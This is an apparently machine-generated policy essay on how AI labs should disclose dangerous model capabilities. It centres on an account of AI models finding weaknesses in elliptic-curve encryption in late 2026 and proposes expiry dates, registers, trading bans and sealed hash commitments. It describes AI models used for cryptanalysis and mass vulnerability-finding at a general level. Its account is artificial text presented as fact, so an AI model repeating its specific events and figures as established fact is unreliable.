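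Clearances would make objecting riskier. A researcher who now tells a reporter about an alarming result risks being fired and perhaps sued, but one who revealed a classified result about ciphers could face ten years in prison. Officials could also end a cleared researcher's career by withdrawing the clearance. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that such decisions belong to the executive branch, and judges have mostly refused to review them since. An inspector general might hear the complaint if the lab worked for an intelligence agency. It is less clear who would hear it if the researcher needed the clearance only for the lab's own work.

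## Proposals for making private disclosure accountable

In June 2024, more than two years before the encryption warning, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposed a clearinghouse for reports of dangerous capabilities. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that Peter Wildeford co-founded, and interviewed 66 experts from governments, AI companies, think tanks and universities.

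### The 2024 clearinghouse

Under the proposal, anyone who finds a dangerous capability reports it to a coordinator, whether the finder is the lab, an outside evaluator such as METR, a government tester or an independent researcher. The coordinator, ideally a US government office chosen by Congress, sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to "defenders", meaning whoever can reduce the harm. For a hacking capability, the defender would mainly be CISA. For a biological one, the defenders might be the health department and the companies that make DNA to order.

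In the proposal's worked example, a lab discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure by itself. The lab tells the coordinator, who tells CISA, which checks the result and alerts the National Security Council. The lab tightens its security, and federal agencies then work with it to find and patch flaws across several sectors. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, attacks, and achieves very little. The plan depends on attackers either not knowing about the capability or not having access to a model that has it.

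Officials have since put parts of these proposals in place. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and California protects some whistleblowers. The Treasury's June 2026 clearinghouse deals with software flaws but doesn't warn agencies about what a new model can do. Congress has not created a coordinator. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order that made federal reporting compulsory. CISA, the main defender in the example, did not have access to Mythos two weeks after Glasswing opened.

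O'Brien and colleagues designed the system to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of a dangerous capability. That helps security, but it also adds another office that has to be trusted with the secret.

### What regulators should get and what the public should get

In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, an earlier British proposal, Mulani and Whittlestone suggested that labs voluntarily report each major model's computing power and test results to the government, ideally a month before training began and again a month before release. Only a few trusted officials would see the full reports. The reporting schedule would partly fix a weakness in today's testing, which labs mostly arrange just before a launch.

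Charnock and colleagues address models used inside labs, where the encryption findings arose. They suggest questions about a model's capabilities, uses and safeguards, and about who controls it. The public would learn what kinds of work the model does and how it scores on a few standard tests. Regulators and auditors would also learn exactly where the lab uses it and how long it runs without human intervention. They would be told how much computing power it gets if a public summary of that would reveal too much. Labs could delay publishing some facts, such as which public models the model is related to, and would update the test scores every 90 days or after a major change, whichever came first.

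The standard tests they name measure software engineering and AI research, so a model could learn to attack ciphers without its scores showing it. Their question about how far internal models have pulled ahead of public ones in areas such as hacking is more useful here. A lab that answered it honestly last autumn would have had to mention cryptography, at least to a regulator.

These proposals specify who is told what, but they do less to stop those people from keeping quiet too long, choosing recipients unfairly or profiting from what they know. The rules below would help, and most have precedents in finance or software security.

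### An expiry date

People who keep a secret can usually find a reason to keep it longer. An expiry date on the secrecy requires them to get permission to extend it, as the SEC's rule on delaying reports of cyberattacks does.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic promised to publish the details of certain software flaws no later than 135 days after reporting them to the people who could fix them. Because the 135 days don't begin until Anthropic reports a flaw, there is not yet a deadline for the confirmed flaws it is still waiting to report. For dangerous capabilities, it would be better to count from the day the lab's own staff confirm the finding.

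A single disclosure deadline can't suit every case, though. Cloudflare's *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (September 2026) gave 2029 as the company's target for finishing its own move to post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare was building an AI tool just to find everywhere its code uses cryptography. If a company this well prepared needs three years, publishing a method of attack after 90 days would be reckless, but so would keeping completely silent about it for three years.

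The solution is to schedule the release of each kind of information separately. The fact that a capability exists could come out within 30 days, along with advice on what to do. The kind of system affected could follow after 90 days. The method would have no fixed release date, but someone other than its holder would review every six months whether to keep it secret. The most likely failure is that extensions of secrecy become routine, as they seem to have done with patent secrecy orders. Requiring the approver to publish the reasons for each extension afterwards would help a little.

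### A second recipient with no stake in the secret

The NSA can use a weak cipher for spying, and a lab may want to protect its reputation or its lead, so neither is neutral about when to tell the public. A second recipient would hold the same report, decide whether to extend the secrecy period, and be able to reveal that the capability exists, without the details, without anyone's consent.

It is hard to find a suitable organization to decide when a lab's findings should be made public. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, which breaks codes. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has no spying role, but the US government is very unlikely to let a foreign agency make that decision for an American lab. CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon has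 handled undisclosed flaws for decades, but the federal government provides much of its funding. The most realistic choice may be a small panel drawn from several institutions, like the appeals committee in the 1981 scheme for reviewing academic papers.

Each extra recipient could leak or become a target for spies. The panel may also slowly lose its independence. If members need the NSA's goodwill to see the next report, they may hesitate to publish against its wishes. Some academic cryptographers reportedly kept quiet in December for this reason. Fixed terms that neither the labs nor the agency can end early would make that hesitation less likely.

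### Published criteria and a register of recipients

Published criteria let excluded organisations see why they were left out and what they would have to change. Anthropic's October rules for access to Mythos show that a lab can publish detailed criteria without obviously helping attackers. If a rule required only "criteria", labs would probably publish factors as vague as OpenAI's, so it should require conditions that applicants can prove they meet.

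The register would record who received what, on which date, on what terms, and who chose the recipients. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, listed companies already keep a similar list of everyone with access to inside information, including the time they got it, and give it to the regulator on request. Publishing the names immediately would show spies whom to target, so the register should be made public only after the public warning. It should also record how many people in each organisation were told, because an entry for "Amazon" could cover two engineers or two thousand.

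The events of December show how little outsiders know without a dated register. Robinson names SpaceX among the companies behind the joint statement of 2 December, but Anthropic's published version does not include SpaceX. In an interview the day before the warning, Prince told Nolan that AI was on course to break some of the mathematics that keeps the internet secure. Readers can't tell whether he was giving his own opinion or already knew about the findings. Landymore notes that Cloudflare had promoted its post-quantum encryption days before the announcement. That may well have been a response to the public rumours, but a register would show whether Cloudflare had been told about the findings by then.

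### A trading ban

When bitcoin slid on 3 December, shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose 13.5% and 14%, according to The Standard's *Bitcoin slides after encryption alert, Nvidia dips as CEO grilled*. Both companies are in Project Glasswing, but nothing public shows that either heard about the encryption findings early. Under current law, someone who traded after hearing about them early could have several defences, and a lab might be free to trade on its own discovery.

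A simple trading ban would close most of these gaps. Everyone briefed, including the lab's own staff, would sign one document promising both to keep the secret and not to trade until two full trading days after the announcement. The ban should cover the same assets every time, such as shares in AI and security companies, crypto-assets and prediction-market contracts, because a list drawn up for each secret could give it away. For example, an engineer told not to sell bitcoin could guess which ciphers were weak.

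Under the ban, an engineer who already owned bitcoin would have to hold it while knowing why it might fall, and some engineers would decline the briefing. JPMorganChase can't stop trading, so the ban would have to apply to the people who were briefed, and the bank would have to keep them apart from its traders, as banks already do with staff who know about takeovers. In a case like this one, the ban would end too early, because people who know how strong the attack is still know far more than the market after the announcement. But it wouldn't be sensible to freeze their savings until 2029. The ban would also be hard to enforce against anyone who traded through a friend.

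### A duty to explain

Caputo and colleagues wrote that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. A duty to explain would require the lab and the lead agency to state publicly, within, say, 90 days of the finding, when they learned of it, whom they told, why they waited and what they would do differently. The PHP Foundation published a similar account on the day it released its October patches, and openly blamed its own structure.

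When a finding is public, outsiders explain much of it. Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and reduced AES on 28 July. By the next day, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had posted more than 2,000 words about them in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*. Outsiders cannot do that for a secret method, so the people who hold it have to explain more.

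The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body of officials and industry experts, could have asked questions about private disclosures. It began investigating serious cyber incidents in 2022. In 2024 it blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a breach in which Chinese hackers read American officials' email. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

Companies would worry that a frank account would be used against them in court. US law on air accidents deals with this by keeping the safety board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. A more likely problem is that the account would be bland, with everything awkward put in a classified annex. If the questions were set in advance, readers could at least see each refusal to answer.

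### Proving later what a lab knew

An explanation is hard to trust if outsiders can't check its dates, and Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding theirs. A hash, the short code that Anthropic already publishes for software flaws, would let them keep the dates secret now and prove them later. It would work like this:

1. The lab writes a report, R, saying what it found, when, and whom it has told.
2. It generates a long random number, r, and adds it to the report. Without r, someone who suspected what a short report said could compute the hash of their guess and see whether it matched.
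3. It computes h = SHA3-512(r ‖ R), where ‖ means "followed by". SHA3-512 is a public formula that turns a file of any length into 512 bits. Changing one comma in the report changes about half of them, and nobody knows a way to work back from h to the report.
4. It publishes h somewhere it can't later alter, such as a newspaper. A company called Surety has done this with hashes in the *New York Times* since 1995.
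5. It gives r and R, sealed, to the second recipient, so that the lab can't lose them.
6. When the secrecy ends, the lab or the second recipient publishes r and R. Anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the answer with the newspaper.

If the released report's hash matches the one printed in the newspaper, the lab had that exact text by the day the newspaper came out. To cheat, it would have to find two different texts with the same hash, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The lab can also seal the date and the affected cipher separately from the method, so that it could reveal the date and cipher after 90 days and keep the method sealed for years.

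A hash that matches a report published later does not show that the report was true, or that the lab didn't know its contents earlier. A dishonest lab could post hashes of ten contradictory reports and publish only the flattering one. The rules should therefore require labs to number their hashes and eventually publish every report, leaving out any method that is still dangerous. Anthropic does part of this in its public ledger, which had 7,349 hashes in November. When it withdraws a finding, the hash stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. A copy of the page saved by an outsider is better evidence of timing than the dates Anthropic lists.

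A hash published unexpectedly could also alert attackers. A lab could avoid this by publishing one every Monday and sealing an empty file when it had nothing to report.

Stronger tools exist, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince readers that a claim is true without revealing why. Google used one to keep a breakthrough in quantum computing secret, but the secrecy backfired, according to Bischoff in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*. Even a proof that works perfectly shows rivals that the search is worth funding, while a routine hash reveals nothing to them.

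### The encryption case under these rules

The real dates are secret, but press reports give some idea of them. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relays a New York Times report of 7 December that the weakness is in elliptic curve cryptography. The newspaper's sources said Anthropic had known since at least October and OpenAI replicated the result in November. The labs say they found their weaknesses "separately". Sealed reports from both could show who knew what first, though not whether one had a hint from the other.

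Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic confirmed the weakness on 15 October. The table applies a 30-day limit to the bare fact and a 90-day limit to the cipher, the register and the explanation.

| Date | What actually happened | What the public would have had under the rules | What attackers might have gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October | Nothing public | One more hash in a weekly series | Nothing |
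| 14 November | Nothing public | The fact of a weakness, advice to change ciphers, and word that the new standards were sound | Confirmation, 18 days early, that a search could succeed |
| 30 November | Anthropic's lattice papers; a report of OpenAI's pause | Enough to see that the papers were a separate matter | Little |
| 2 December | Warnings in two different tones | Nothing new | Little |
| 5 December | The labs say the new standards are unaffected | Nothing new, having heard it three weeks earlier | Little |
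| 7 December | The press names elliptic curves | No official confirmation yet | The name, from the press |
| 13 January 2027 | Still to come | The cipher, the list of recipients and an explanation | Confirmation of the name, but no method |

Under these rules, the public would have heard the main fact 18 days sooner. That would have made little difference to a repair that takes years, but it might have mattered to people who bought bitcoin in late November. The bigger benefit would have been hearing one clear message before the rumours began. The press reported the name of the cipher sooner than these rules would have made it public.

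Attackers already had reason to suspect something. On 22 October, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) pointed to an article that asked why a list of 376 mathematical papers from OpenAI included no cryptography, and said that labs had begun quietly testing whether their models could break important systems. An official notice would still have confirmed the suspicion. According to Birch, Mythos needed only about 60 hours to find the weakness in HAWK, so 18 days could be useful to a rival with a model that strong. Few rivals are likely to have had one in November, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can be sure.

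The result also depends heavily on what starts the disclosure period. VandeHei writes that the private talks began in the summer, when the labs were reporting faster progress than expected. If that had counted as a finding on 1 August, disclosure of the fact would have been due by the end of the month, three months before the warning. If only a finished attack counts, disclosure might not be due yet. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, and these rules would need a much better one.

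### Objections

The most serious objection is that strict rules would discourage labs from testing. If a confirmed finding triggers a deadline, freezes employees' savings and leads to a public account of mistakes, it is easier not to run the test. Mulani and Whittlestone saw this problem in their own much gentler scheme, and suggested assurances about how officials could use the reports, and possibly protection from liability. O'Brien and colleagues add that labs fear leaks of trade secrets, and that a tester whose model produced nuclear secrets might commit a crime just by receiving the answer. Fear can also lead labs to report everything to be safe, which would swamp the coordinator.

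The present system also discourages testing, since labs that reported their progress were asked to pause. Legal protection for honest reports would solve part of this problem, and the rules could also require testing. It would be better to start with the measures that burden labs least, which are the sealed hash and the second recipient.

Another objection is that deadlines would often run out before repairs are finished, as the long queue of unpatched open-source flaws suggests. Separate dates work fairly well for ciphers, because knowing that elliptic curves are weak gives an attacker little help in breaking one, but they work badly for ordinary software, where an attacker with a model like Mythos needs little more than a program's name. Carlini and colleagues used Mythos to search the operating system OpenBSD a thousand times for under $20,000 and got several dozen findings. For software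 flaws, the lab should usually keep the program's name secret until a patch exists, and it should publish how many flaws are overdue for a patch.

The rules would also apply only in the United States, because *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by O'Brien and colleagues, is limited to American companies, law and government. It says that covering other countries would need further work. It suggests that officials could pass warnings to close intelligence partners, and Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* also calls for secure channels for sharing news of capabilities with allies. Neither proposal covers China, which since 2021 has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to a government ministry within two days. A Chinese lab that found the same weakness as an American lab might tell only its own government.

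If only American labs disclosed dangerous capabilities, they would give rivals useful hints and get none back. That is a good reason to keep the methods secret, but a poor reason to hide that a capability exists. American hospitals and banks need to know that they should strengthen their defenses quickly if a foreign government may already know about a weakness in their systems.
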